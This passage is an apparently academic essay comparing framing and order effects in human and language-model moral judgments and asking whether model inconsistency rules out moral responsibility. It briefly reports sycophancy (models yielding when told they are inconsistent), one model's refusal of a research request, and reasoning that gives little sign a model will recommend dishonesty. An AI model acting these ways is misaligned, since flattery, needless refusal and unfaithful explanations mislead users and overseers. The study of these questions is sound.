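LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct switched to the other outcome in 20% of dilemmas when Oh and Demberg changed the labels. If half of those switches went each way, a between-subjects experiment would have found no effect, because each outcome's total would be the same under both sets of labels.

A researcher who has a model's answers to both versions can always calculate the gap between the totals. But a gap between two groups of people only limits how many of them would flip, and the exact number can't be calculated from it. Most existing results on people can therefore be compared with results on models only as gaps. A few experiments already allow this comparison. Cheung and colleagues measured the yes-no bias of people and models in percentage points, and Bessis and colleagues measured the effect of evidence order on both using the same ten-point guilt scale.

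The statistic *d* is much riskier to compare, because it divides the shift by the spread of the answers. Suppose a new wording moves people's average rating by 0.3 points and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* is 0.2, which psychologists call small. If the same wording moves a model's average rating by 0.3 points, but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.1 across runs, *d* is 3. The model looks fifteen times as sensitive only because its ratings vary less from run to run than people's ratings vary from person to person.

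Even among people, *d* depends on the design. If the ratings of both versions are equally spread out, the two kinds of *d* are related by

*d*(within) = *d*(between) / √(2(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between a person's ratings of the two versions. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated identical dilemmas a week apart, the average correlation was 0.66. With that value, a between-subjects *d* of 0.50 becomes a within-subject *d* of 0.61. So much of the difference between the averages that McDonald and colleagues found for the two designs (0.50 and 0.67) could come from the formula alone.

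The conversion can also go the other way. Landy (2023), who studied moral preference reversals with Sager, had 134 students judge sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions about two weeks apart. In one session they chose between actions or rated them, and in the other they used *matching*, in which people typically supply a number that would make two options equal. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.86. Landy reports a *d* of 0.81, but dividing that difference by the spread of the scores gives about 1.0. Reporting percentages or points on a shared scale avoids this problem.

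### Subtracting random variation

Suppose that a model favours an action with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. If each answer comes from a fresh session, one answer to each wording will disagree at the rate

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two answers to the first wording disagree at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two answers to the second at the rate 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these is the noise floor for the pair:

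*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the noise floor from the disagreement between wordings leaves

*p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8, answers to the two wordings disagree 26% of the time. Repeating the first wording would produce disagreement 18% of the time and repeating the second 32%, an average of 25%. Only one percentage point of the 26 is therefore due to the change in wording. The 26% figure greatly exaggerates the effect, but that one point understates it, because the wording changed the probability by ten points. That point is the square of the shift (0.01 = 0.1²), so taking its square root gives the size of the shift.

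The table shows how differently three measures can treat the same model.

| Probability under each wording | Single answers disagree | Average noise floor | Shift in probability | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 90% | 10% | 9% | 10 points | Unchanged |
| 90% and 80% | 26% | 25% | 10 points | Unchanged |
| 55% and 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 10 points | Reversed |
| 99% and 1% | 98% | 2% | 98 points | Reversed |

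In the first three rows, the wording has the same effect on the probability. The rate of disagreement mostly reflects how undecided the model was to begin with, and the number of reversed verdicts depends on whether the shift moves the probability across 50%.

Over many cases, the square root of the average remainder gives a typical shift, with large shifts counted more heavily. A flip rate of 20% with a noise floor of 18% corresponds to a substantial typical shift of about 14 points, but detecting it would take a lot of data. With 500 pairs of answers, a flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a remainder of two points could easily be due to chance. The remainder also doesn't show the direction of the shifts. A wording that makes half the cases look better and the other half worse will produce a remainder even though the average gap is zero.

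For verdicts with more than two options, the remainder is half the sum of the squared differences in each option's probability. In either case, the flip rate and the noise floor must count disagreements in the same way, but in published figures they often don't. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured noise as the share of posts on which three runs of the same text did not all give the same verdict. With two possible verdicts, this share is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is one and a half times the rate at which two single runs disagree. But they counted a flip when the verdict on an edited post differed from the majority verdict of the three original runs, and taking a majority removes some of the randomness.

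Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a post 90% of the time, and editing the post has no effect. Three runs on the original post will then fail to agree 27% of the time and two runs 18% of the time, but the verdict on the edited post will differ from the original majority only 12% of the time. With two possible verdicts, this flip rate is always between a third and two-thirds of the rate at which three runs fail to agree. Given the average noise floor of 8.3%, noise alone should therefore have flipped the verdict on about 3% to 6% of the edited posts, whereas the verdict flipped on 7.5% of posts with surface edits. This calculation is approximate because the posts had five possible verdicts, but it suggests that the surface edits may have had a small effect after all, perhaps because a few of them removed a relevant detail. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, which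 clearly exceeds the noise on any of these measures.

### One person or a crowd

A model that approves of an action in 90 of 100 runs could be compared to one person who is strongly but not completely inclined to approve, or to 100 people of whom 90 approve. Researchers who use models to predict survey results take the second view. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested its model, Chiron, on 15 studies with 45 experimental conditions, drawing as many independent answers for each condition as there had been human participants.

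*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) describes a third possibility, that a model's output is closer to a population average or to a summary of human knowledge, such as a library. Treating an average as an individual can bias the conclusions. For example, if 60% of people approve of an action, a model that represents the majority view may approve every time. We could not infer from this consistency whether those people would be consistent individually.

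The choice matters for the model that approved 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other. If the model resembles one person, that person would contradict herself in 26% of pairs of answers, mostly because she had never quite made up her mind. The model should then be compared with individuals who answer the same questions repeatedly. If it resembles a crowd, most of that 26% is disagreement between different people, not inconsistency. The model's ten-point gap should then be compared with the gap between two groups of people. The limits on group percentages imply that between 10% and 30% of this imaginary crowd would change their verdicts.

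Wasson and colleagues provide some evidence against the crowd interpretation. If each member of a crowd ranked moral wrongs consistently, the crowd's choices would pass their random utility test, even if every member made random slips at the same rate, because such slips only pull the probabilities towards 50%. Only 13 of the models' 60 sets of choices passed. A preference for one position could have caused some of the failures, and most models passed once Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all the levels of severity. But averaging also hides the instability that a comparison with people needs to measure.

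People's choices vary a good deal from one session to the next, though somewhat less than they vary from person to person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session of each participant's kidney decisions, then used it to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients. In their larger study, the models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs. Models of two different people agreed on about 73%, but these had the advantage of more data because each used all of a person's sessions. Part of the disagreement between sessions also comes from limited data, since even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule reached only 89%.

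The parity argument draws conclusions from an individual's failings, so it needs the comparison with one person. But researchers don't have to decide what a model really resembles if they publish *p* and *q* for every case, because readers can then calculate both the gap and the disagreement between answers. Wasson and colleagues point out that the software for some models reveals these probabilities in a single trial. Researchers can estimate them for people only by asking repeatedly.

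### Giving people and models comparable conditions

People can remember their earlier answers, while models usually start afresh, and this can make people look more consistent than models. Researchers can disguise the repetition, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and Boerstler and colleagues did, but the disguise can itself affect the answer. Alternatively, they can give the model a memory by putting its earlier answers into the conversation. Both methods are informative, since the first tests how stable a judgment is when it is made anew, and the second tests whether the person or model recognises and keeps to an earlier answer.

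*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a way to think about such differences by distinguishing *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped, but still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, even though they know something about gravity. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

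Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, using examples from computer vision. One is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes to an image, which people don't notice, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers designed the changes to fool programs fitted with a model of the human retina, the changes became large enough that people who saw the image only briefly also saw a dog.

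Labels may work in the same way for moral dilemmas. Someone reading about a car crash may pay so little attention to whether an outcome is called "Case 1" or "(A)" that the label can't influence her. Her consistency would then partly reflect inattention rather than a judgment that labels are irrelevant. A model processes the label along with the rest of the prompt. An experimenter could make people attend to the labels by asking them to type the label as their answer, or could remove the labels from the models' prompts and ask the models to name the action instead.

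Firestone's next suggestion is to put people under the same limits as machines. Image programs have confidently classified meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Many experiments on moral judgment also require a model to answer with one word or number, without reasoning. People taking the same test should also have to choose an answer, without saying "it depends" and perhaps with little time to think. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. Following an unusual answer format is one such demand.

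Firestone's third suggestion is to adapt a task to people and models separately when the same version would not test both well. For example, a study of how people learn from rewards may give adults money and children stickers. A moral experiment could use written cases for both people and models but let people take breaks so that fatigue does not affect their answers.

Researchers need to take particular care with the response format, because it changes people's judgments as well as models'. The students in Landy's experiment gave markedly different answers when they used matching, but their answers did not detectably differ between choosing and rating. If people rated actions and models chose between them, a researcher could not tell whether a difference in consistency came from the judge or the response format.

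Firestone also describes a difference that survived these adjustments, so they need not excuse every failure. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. Neither poor eyesight nor a restrictive list of answers could explain this, so he thinks the difference is probably deep. A moral inconsistency that disappears when a researcher changes the answer format is more likely to be a problem of performance than of competence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" fits this description, since its ratings of the same actions were fairly stable. An inconsistency that persists across formats, with and without reasoning, is better evidence of a missing competence.

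Critics can also overestimate how consistent people are. Many of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed a verdict within about a week, when only the characters' names had changed. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A critic who expected a model never to change its verdict, on the assumption that people never do, would be making this mistake. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, similarly warn that a human point of view can distort how researchers interpret a machine's results.

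### Cases chosen because they cause trouble

Researchers became interested in labels and answer positions partly because changing them alters language models' answers, and in "saved" and "killed" because the choice between them alters people's answers. A comparison that uses only the changes known to affect one group will tend to make the other look more consistent.

Firestone gives an example of this from vision research. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks slightly. Machines' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, and the researchers inferred that people and machines recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But the patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches selected by testing a machine, the machine's accuracy also dropped sharply. People and machines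 relied on different parts of the image, but their pattern of success and failure was similar.

Selecting the edits that shift models' answers most also exaggerates their effect by chance alone. Suppose that 100 edits all shift people's and models' answers by five points, and that a small pilot study on models measures each shift with a standard error of ten points. The ten edits with the largest measured effects will seem to shift models' answers by about 22 points on average. If the researcher then tests those ten on people, they will shift people's answers by about five points, and models will look about four times as sensitive. The researcher can correct this by discarding the pilot results and collecting new data on those ten edits from both models and people.

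Publication has a similar effect on human results, which is why McDonald and colleagues' average fell by more than half when they corrected for it. Comparing a published human average with a model's results on every edit the researchers tried could therefore make people look more changeable than they are.

### A fair test

A fair test would start with new dilemmas that could not have appeared in any model's training data, ranging from cases on which nearly everyone agrees to cases that divide people. The researchers would fix the list of edits to these dilemmas before collecting any data. The list should include changes to wording and case order, which are known to affect people, and changes to labels and option order, which are known to affect models. It should also include neutral edits chosen at random and small changes to the facts that ought to alter the verdict.

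Each person would judge the original version of a case twice and the edited version twice, in random order, over four sessions a week apart. Each session would include other cases to make the repetition harder to notice. The noise floor is how often a person's two answers to the same version differ, and the flip rate is how often their answers to different versions differ. With a random order, the average time between two identical versions is the same as between two different ones, so ordinary changes of mind do not count as effects of the edit. To test case order, the two versions would be two sequences of the same cases.

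The models would answer the same questions in fresh sessions, and again with their earlier answers in the conversation. The researchers would mix the versions within each day, in case the company changes the software during the experiment. Both people and models would choose between two described actions, and some of each would have to explain their choice before giving it. Testing models with reasoning turned on and off would show how much their inconsistency depends on having a chance to think.

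The human part would require many answers. If an edit typically changes the probability of approval from 90% to 80%, the flip rate exceeds the noise floor by only one percentage point. Detecting this with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 4,200 sets of four answers, for example from 210 people who each judge 20 cases. It would take more if some people change their answers much more than others. Many participants would also drop out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and had usable answers from 241 after three sessions, and only 29 of the 82 people in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study completed all ten sessions. Those who stay may be unusually careful. Measuring only the average gap would take far fewer answers, since about 200 people per version would be enough to detect a ten-point gap on a single case, but it would miss shifts that cancel out.

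The researchers should report each model's results beside the range of results for individual people, since an average would hide how much people differ. In the controversial kidney decisions that Boerstler and colleagues studied, some people always made the same choice and others split their choices evenly. The researchers should also report results for each kind of edit separately, because a model may be steadier than most people when the order of cases changes but less steady when the labels change. A model would meet the standard of human-level consistency for one kind of edit if its typical shift, after correcting for noise, were no larger than people's, and if it responded at least as well as they did when the facts changed.

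## Which inconsistencies count against moral responsibility

A fair test would show how inconsistent people and models are, but not how much inconsistency a morally responsible agent can have. Fischer and Ravizza's theory helps because it ties responsibility to a capacity to respond to reasons and specifies roughly how reliable that capacity must be.

### How reliable the capacity must be

Fischer and Ravizza assess the *mechanism* behind an action, the kind of process that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge. If a woman thinks it over and then steals a bicycle, it doesn't matter to her responsibility that she would ignore every reason under hypnosis, because hypnosis did not produce the theft.

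Todd and Tognazzini set out the conditions under which a mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive*. In simplified form, they are:

1. There are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of mechanism operates, and she recognises the reason.
2. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral.
3. In at least one possible situation of this kind, she acts differently for that reason.

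This is a compromise between two requirements that Fischer and Ravizza reject. The stronger one is that the agent act on sufficient reasons whenever she has them, which would excuse anyone who did wrong despite having sufficient reason not to. The weaker one is only that she respond to reasons in at least one possible situation. The concert-goer who would balk at a price of $5 million but not at $6 million could meet it.

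The theory tolerates occasional failure because it concerns which reasons the mechanism can recognise, and one lapse doesn't show that the mechanism lacks this ability. Fischer and Ravizza call the amount of regularity required "a matter of judgment". They are more lenient about acting on reasons, since they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject this claim, but the dispute matters little here because framing effects mostly concern recognition. Someone who condemns throwing the switch after reading Push has changed her view of what she should do, rather than failed to act on it.

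When the reasons on each side are almost equally strong, there may be no sufficient reason to prefer either option, so someone who chooses differently the next day has not necessarily missed a sufficient reason. Changing an answer is much more worrying in an easy case, where the reasons clearly favor one option.

Todd and Tognazzini think Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility are too easy to meet. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see yours that way. He recognises reasons regularly enough to meet the conditions, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that his pattern is too strange to be understandable, their theory also implies that he is not responsible for slapping Jessica, even though he does recognise her pain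 as a reason not to.

As one remedy, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason she acted against. Under that requirement, a good general record of recognising reasons would not be enough to make someone responsible on a particular occasion. This matters for a human or artificial judge who recognises a reason under one wording but misses it under another.

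### The challenge from situationist psychology

*Situationism* holds that people's surroundings influence their behaviour much more than we usually assume. Brink's *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* describes several of its best-known experiments. In one, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who believed they were early, 63% helped him, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. In another, 16 of 18 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with one of 24 who had not found a coin.

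The coin experiment was tiny, and larger studies of smells and cleanliness have often failed to find the effects that small ones reported. Stanley Milgram's experiments support the challenge better. He asked participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the version Brink describes, 62.5% continued to the maximum, despite the other person's screams and then silence.

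The philosopher John Doris argues that such findings threaten the idea that people can generally recognise reasons and control themselves accordingly. Dana Nelkin puts the worry in terms of ability, writing that the participants seem to be acting for bad reasons, or at least not for good ones, and "they seem stuck doing so" (quoted in Warmke's *Responsibility and Situationism*, 2022).

Warmke separates three ways a student who walked past the man could have gone wrong. She may not have noticed him, she may have noticed him without seeing his condition as a reason to help, or she may have seen the reason but failed to act on it. Not noticing him does not by itself count against her responsiveness to reasons, just as it would not if a metal screen had hidden him. The other two possibilities do threaten it.

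Doris adds that people are often unaware of what influences them. Brink replies that responsibility requires the capacity to recognise and act on reasons, not an understanding of one's own psychology. On this view, a judge who is unaware that a defendant's likeability has swayed her can still be responsible for her ruling. By the same reasoning, a model's failure to identify what influenced its verdict would not by itself rule out responsibility.

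### Unexercised, weakened and local capacities

Brink's main reply is that the experiments show how people behaved, not what they were capable of. A good golfer sometimes misses a putt she could have made. If we excused people whenever they failed to use a capacity, nobody would be to blame for anything, because every wrongdoer has failed to use one.

Brink tests whether someone had the capacity by asking what she would have done in modestly different circumstances. In Milgram's experiments, 30% of participants went to the maximum shock when they had to place the other person's hand on the shock plate, and 20% did when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions remotely. When participants chose the level themselves, 95% refused to go beyond the point where the other person protested. The variations used different participants, so they are indirect evidence about any one person,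 but they suggest that most people could recognise the reasons to stop.

The same defence can be made for order effects. A woman who condemns Switch because she has just condemned Push would presumably approve of diverting the trolley onto an empty track. She therefore still has the capacity to see that saving lives is a reason to act.

This kind of evidence is also available for models, and it can be more direct, because a researcher can give the same model both versions in fresh sessions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave different ratings to dilemmas to which it nearly always answered "no", which looks like a capacity that the yes-no format kept it from using. Brink's test has limits, though. Imagining that a golfer had first become Tiger Woods doesn't show that she could have made a putt. Similarly, retraining a model and then testing it wouldn't show what the original model could have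 done, but asking the original for a rating is a modest change.

In *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?* (2017), McKenna and Warmke defend a view they call *pessimistic realism*. Warmke later explains that, on this view, situations may weaken people's capacities or interfere with their use, but usually not enough to put people below the threshold for responsibility. The view is pessimistic because trivial things influence us so easily, which may be a reason to blame one another less.

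Warmke admits that this leaves a hard question, because if someone constantly fails to respond to good reasons, at some point it becomes implausible that she still has the capacity to respond to them. The same question arises for the parity argument, because its third premise is about "the same failing". If people remain responsible because framing weakens their capacity only slightly, a model that framing affects much more severely does not have the same failing.

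Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, takes the threat more seriously. He thinks we can answer most of it only by giving up familiar assumptions about responsible agency. On his account, as Warmke describes it, a person's responsiveness to reasons depends on her circumstances. To find out whether a hurried student could respond to the reasons to help, we should look at other situations in which she is hurried, because her behavior when she has time is weak evidence.

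In *Situations and Responsiveness to Reasons*, Sartorio identifies a problem for replies that appeal to other possible situations. According to Warmke, the difficulty is deciding which features to keep the same. If we keep them all, we learn nothing about how the student responds to different reasons, but if we change too many, we are no longer asking about her actual situation.

Framing experiments suggest a practical way to test whether a model responds to reasons, which is to keep the wording fixed and vary the reasons. LLaMa2-7B-chat nearly always chose "(B)", so it was hardly responding to reasons under those labels. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct's choices between humans and pets were mostly steady, which suggests that it could respond to at least that difference. On Vargas's approach, an agent can be responsive to reasons under one wording and unresponsive under another. The parity argument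 would then have to compare people and models in particular circumstances, and failure in one format would not disqualify a model in every other.

### Three consistent positions

Someone who applies the same theory to people and models can consistently say any of the following:

- **Both pass.** Their inconsistencies are lapses or partial impairments that leave enough responsiveness to reasons.
- **Neither passes.** Anyone whose verdict depends on wording or order is not responding to reasons well enough to be responsible for it.
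- **A stated difference separates them.** People pass and models do not, or the reverse, because their inconsistencies differ in a way that matters to the theory.

It would be inconsistent to treat a changed verdict as a lapse in a person but as proof of incapacity in a model without explaining what makes the two cases different.

The claim that neither people nor models pass is hard to accept in general, because it would excuse almost everyone. A more plausible, narrower claim is that a person may not be fully responsible for a verdict that wording alone determined, though she is responsible for most of her other verdicts. If so, the same must be true of a model that responds to reasons in most cases.

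The claim that both people and models pass also needs evidence, because even if inconsistency does not rule out the capacity to respond to reasons, that does not show the capacity is present. We have spent our lives seeing other people respond to reasons, but someone has to show that a model does. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a difference separates people from models.

### How often the judgment fails

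The most obvious criterion is how often judgments change, but the published figures for people and models overlap. Demaree-Cotton estimates that a new frame would change at least a fifth of people's judgments on average, while the rates for models range from about 8% to 53%. These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that frequency counts against some models much more than others.

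Flip rates are also incomplete evidence about responsiveness, because they don't measure whether a judge changes her verdict when she should. We can measure how often her verdict changes when a decisive fact does, and compare that with how often it changes when only the wording does. The table makes this comparison for four imaginary judges who choose between two verdicts.

| Judge | Changes after a decisive new fact | Changes after new wording | Difference |
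|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Steady but inattentive | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Often swayed but attentive | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The inattentive judge changes its verdict a tenth as often as the attentive judge, but is much worse at recognising reasons. GPT-4o-mini resembled the inattentive judge when it rated shaving an elder almost as harshly as shaming him. Unless it took "shaving" for a misprint of "shaming", it missed a sufficient reason to change its verdict. Missing such a reason is better evidence against responsiveness to reasons than changing an answer to a balanced dilemma.

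Which verdicts change also matters. Both the people in the kidney experiments and the models judging Reddit posts changed their verdicts more often in difficult cases. An agent whose verdicts change in difficult cases but stay steady in clear ones has an understandable pattern of recognition, unlike an agent whose verdicts change in both.

### Whether the trigger resembles a reason

Inconsistencies may also differ in what causes the judgment to change. Someone who hears a recording of hostages screaming may give their suffering too much weight, but suffering is a reason, whereas the letter "B" beside an option is not. An agent that overreacts to suffering still has a recognisable moral outlook, while one that chooses an option because of its letter seems not to be weighing anything.

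The best-supported framing and order effects on people mostly have triggers that resemble reasons. The word "kill" draws attention to a death that really will occur, and seeing Push first reminds people of a principle that might also apply to Switch. But people are also affected by triggers that don't resemble reasons. For example, the previous decision slightly influenced asylum judges.

However, a meaningless trigger can arguably count less against an agent. A voter who ticks the wrong box by mistake has misrecorded her judgment, but the judgment may still be sound. Some of the yes-no bias in models looks like this, since it is tied to a word and leaves their ratings largely intact. Being swayed by screams, by contrast, affects the judgment itself.

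The voter's excuse works only if the mistake is occasional. If she ticked the bottom box at every election, whoever was standing, her votes would not be responses to reasons, even if she had good political opinions. The same is true of a model that nearly always answers "no", particularly if other software acts on the answer. In Huang's experiments, reasoning nearly eliminated several models' large biases toward a particular letter, so this difference seems to apply mainly to models that answer without reasoning.

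### Whether the judge can repair the conflict

An agent that can recognise and correct its own inconsistency probably has a capacity it failed to use the first time. Brink suggests a similar test when he asks whether Milgram's participants would have stopped if someone had asked them to justify the shocks.

The participants in *Fallible but improvable* removed nearly half of their inconsistencies on a second attempt, whereas reflection did not reduce the effect of order on the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. These results are compatible because the philosophers considered each case as it came, and nobody showed them a conflict in their answers and asked them to resolve it. Seeing a conflict may help where general reflection does not. But if even experts need somebody to point out a conflict, responsibility can't depend on finding every conflict unaided.

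The evidence for models is less direct. Most of the rewording experiments gave each version in a fresh session, so the models could not compare their conflicting answers. Asking for more thought also had uneven effects. GPT-5.2 became more sensitive to the order of evidence when told to be prepared to justify its judgment.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives an informal example of a model changing its answer for a reason. He asked two AI systems to help him find people who wanted to get around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex refused. Claude was reluctant at first, but explained its concerns and was willing to help once Lazar had addressed them. Claude's behavior is closer to responsiveness to reasons than a fixed refusal is, though one anecdote can't show how reliably Claude distinguishes a good reply from a bad one.

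A proper experiment would have to deal with *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with the user, because a model that changes its verdict when told it is inconsistent may only be giving in. In some sessions, the experimenter could show the model two of its verdicts that conflict, and in others insist that two compatible verdicts conflict. A model that understood the problem would revise one of the conflicting verdicts and defend the compatible ones. People should take the same test, since some of them would also give in.

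It would also be worth checking whether the correction lasts. A model normally loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or uses it in training. People can remember a correction, but the order of trolley cases still affected philosophers who said they had a stable opinion about them.

### Whether one mechanism gives both answers

Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires the same kind of mechanism to operate in the actual situation and the imagined ones. We usually assume that a person uses ordinary deliberation in all of them. It is less clear what counts as a model's mechanism.

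One candidate is the trained network, which stays the same from one prompt to the next. Another is the *persona*, the fairly consistent set of behaviours and preferences that a model displays. Lazar thinks that a model starts out able to produce a vast number of personas and that later training makes one of them dominant. If a new prompt could easily bring out a different persona, we could learn little from ratings given under one prompt about the mechanism behind a verdict given under another.

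*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of their own. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's MINT Lab, describes some older evidence for this. The abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Most of the variation in people's judgments therefore also had other sources.

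Huang's evidence of a fairly stable stance in newer models suggests the opposite, but it covers only changes to the question, not to the dilemma itself.

Critics who deny that models have a continuing mechanism can't rely on conflicting answers alone to show that a model is unresponsive to reasons. If each prompt brings out a separate mechanism, conflicting answers to two prompts are like a disagreement between two people, which doesn't show that either is unresponsive. The critics would have to show that each mechanism fails to distinguish good reasons from bad under its own prompt. But treating the mechanisms as separate would not help someone who wants to hold the model responsible, because it would be unclear who or what was responsible for both answers.

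### Why correct verdicts are not enough

Brink distinguishes capacity from behaviour, so on his view an agent can make mistakes without lacking the relevant capacity. Haas and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite problem in *Nature*, that an agent can behave well without having the capacity. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model trained on the standard dilemmas could repeat the accepted verdict without responding to the reasons for it.

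Joshua May, one of the researchers, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026) that they recommend testing models on new questions they cannot have seen, with some details that matter morally and others that do not. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but probably not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgment should change with the party but not with the day. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

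*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral abilities. All but one tested verdicts, and 48% also asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the verdicts were really based on those justifications. Almost all the papers used cases whose writers had already picked out the morally important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model.

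Identifying which facts matter is what Fischer and Ravizza mean by recognising reasons, and a tidy dilemma hardly tests it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with non-expert people on standard cases and on cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. According to MINT Lab, the models generally did better than people on the standard cases, but several did significantly worse when irrelevant details were included. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for current ones.

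Lazar views recent models more favourably, as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Lazar argues, in part, that the best models give sophisticated answers to almost any moral question and decide sensibly which requests to refuse across an enormous number of conversations. The range of these successes makes simple memorisation a less plausible explanation, but they are still successes of performance. Lazar also distinguishes understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says the group has mostly studied understanding.

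Snoswell and colleagues look for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate justifications, consistency across morally similar situations, and reasonable mistakes. They accept a range of verdicts rather than a single correct one because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. The requirement that mistakes be reasonable resembles Fischer and Ravizza's understandable pattern, because it allows errors but requires them to make some sense.

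Justifications are the hardest part to test. The study by Yuan and colleagues came close to testing them, and found that a model's written reasoning often gave little sign that it would recommend dishonesty. MINT Lab describes another experiment in which models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. People's explanations can be unreliable too. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, although it seems to have influenced them. Inaccurate explanations alone therefore don't distinguish models from people, but they do make a good explanation weak evidence of competence.

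*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that relies less on verdicts. It checks whether a model identifies the same morally relevant features after a change that should not matter. This is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by recognition. However, a model that listed the same features for every case would pass, so the test would also need to include changes that do matter.

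### What is left of the parity argument

The argument's second premise is that this failing does not by itself remove people's responsibility. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the premise holds if it is about people's general capacity. If the theory is amended as the case of Tony suggests, there may be exceptions on particular occasions when someone could not have recognised the reason she acted against.

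The third premise is also sound, but only if "the same failing" means a failing of similar severity and kind. The weak point is therefore the fourth premise, that language models show the same failing. It is false of LLaMa2-7B-chat choosing between lettered outcomes, because nearly always picking "(B)" is not like judging Switch differently after reading Push. The premise is more plausible for models that respond to decisive facts, give steady answers in clear cases and are inconsistent mostly in close ones. Some recent models seem to fit part of this description, but the experiments have not tested any single model for all of it.

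The parity argument therefore rebuts the claim that any inconsistency proves a model does not respond to moral reasons, but not an objection based on a specific failure, such as ignoring a decisive change in the facts. Neither the frequency of inconsistencies nor the fact that meaningless changes can trigger them separates all models from all people, and the evidence on repair and on a continuing mechanism is too thin to do so.

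### Other conditions of responsibility

Passing this test would not make a model morally responsible, because Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that people make a mechanism their own by coming to believe, usually as they grow up, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. A model can easily state these beliefs, but neither such statements nor consistent verdicts about trolley cases would show that it holds them.

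Fischer treats knowledge as a further condition of responsibility, separate from control. Someone who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink may still be fully able to respond to reasons. Brink adds freedom from coercion, so if robbers force a driver to help them escape, she may have an excuse even though she knows what she is doing.

Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011) instead holds that someone is responsible for an action if and only if she acts with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons. On that view, responsiveness to reasons goes much further towards establishing responsibility, but the agent must be able to act *for* reasons, and producing the answers that reasons support may not be enough.

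## Whether a stricter standard for AI is a double standard

The question of whether a model can be morally responsible for its verdicts is separate from whether anyone should rely on them. A friend who forgets half his appointments is responsible for missing yours, but you would not rely on him to collect your child from school. You can rely on a calculator even though it is not responsible for anything.

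A double standard treats like cases differently without a relevant reason, and which reasons are relevant depends on what is being judged. The number of people who consult a judge does not affect whether she can recognise and act on reasons, so it would be unfair to count her as a responsible agent and exclude a model only because the model has more users. But that number may matter a great deal to how reliable she needs to be. We require more training of airline pilots than of cyclists, and few people would call that unfair. A demand that models be more consistent than people could therefore be unfair as a test of responsibility but reasonable as a condition for using them.

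### How people judge machines

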